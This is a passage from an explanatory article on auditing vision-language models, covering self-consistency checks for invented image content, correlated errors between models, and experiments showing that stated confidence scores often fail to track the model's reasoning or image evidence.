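Changing the form of a question can reveal more than repeating it. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes models that mention a potted plant in a caption but answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. The researchers use such contradictions, including those about relations, to identify invented content. For a diagram, a user could ask for a description of all the links and then ask separately about each direction of the doubtful link. Ling and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-VL 8B to describe the relevant detail before answering substantially reduced its errors. When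 it still made errors, the description was often false, much like the convincing accounts that models give of missing images.

A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two models each get 10% of reversed arrows wrong, both will be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent and on 10% if they fail on the same diagrams. Zhang's results suggest that real models fall in between. When Zhang ranked the questions by how little the blur affected each model, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.40. The average was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families, so choosing another developer's model helps a little.

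Part of this correlation may arise because some questions can be answered without the blurred object, which would affect every model alike. But Zhang also shows six examples in which three models were all wrong, barely affected by the blur, and more than 99% confident. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to check the picture, but their agreement on the usual relation is only weak evidence that the picture shows it, because both probably learned the same prior.

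### Why stated confidence needs its own test

The confidence in Zhang's examples is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. It was the best single indicator of errors in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But it does badly when a prior is strong, because a strong prior makes a model confident even without evidence from the picture.

Users of a chat app more often see a confidence rating that the model writes out, such as "9 out of 10". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether this number depends on the reasoning before it. They had Qwen3-VL 4B solve math problems with images, replaced part of its response with a different version, and asked for its confidence again. The confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases when they replaced the description of the image, and in 58% to 72% when they replaced the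 answer. Some of this may be reasonable, because two wrong answers deserve the same low confidence.

The model's behavior in two further tests is harder to excuse. When Yang and colleagues hid all of the model's reasoning from it, its confidence was higher than when they hid three quarters. And after the model wrote something like "wait, let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases, with no general tendency to fall.

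Extra training may not fix this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

A visual score of 0.3 and a reasoning score of 0.9 give a combined score of 0.45, so doubt about the image lowers the total considerably. This helps only if the visual score falls when the model misreads the image. When Yang and colleagues replaced the description of the image, this model's confidence stayed nearly the same in 82% to 90% of cases, about twice as often as the original model's.

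*Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4V, and found that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy as the researchers corrupted the images.

None of these experiments measured stated confidence on reversed relations, but a model could be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on them. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a model has Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on inheritance and always reports 97% confidence. It would be right 96.99% of the time on a set with 5% reversed diagrams, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated. But it would be right only half the time on the reversed diagrams, while still reporting 97% confidence.

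The user can test for this during the audit with almost no extra work by asking for a confidence score with each answer. The user then compares the average score for correct answers on the conflicting pictures with the average for prior-following errors. If the two are about the same, the scores don't help the user choose which answers to check.
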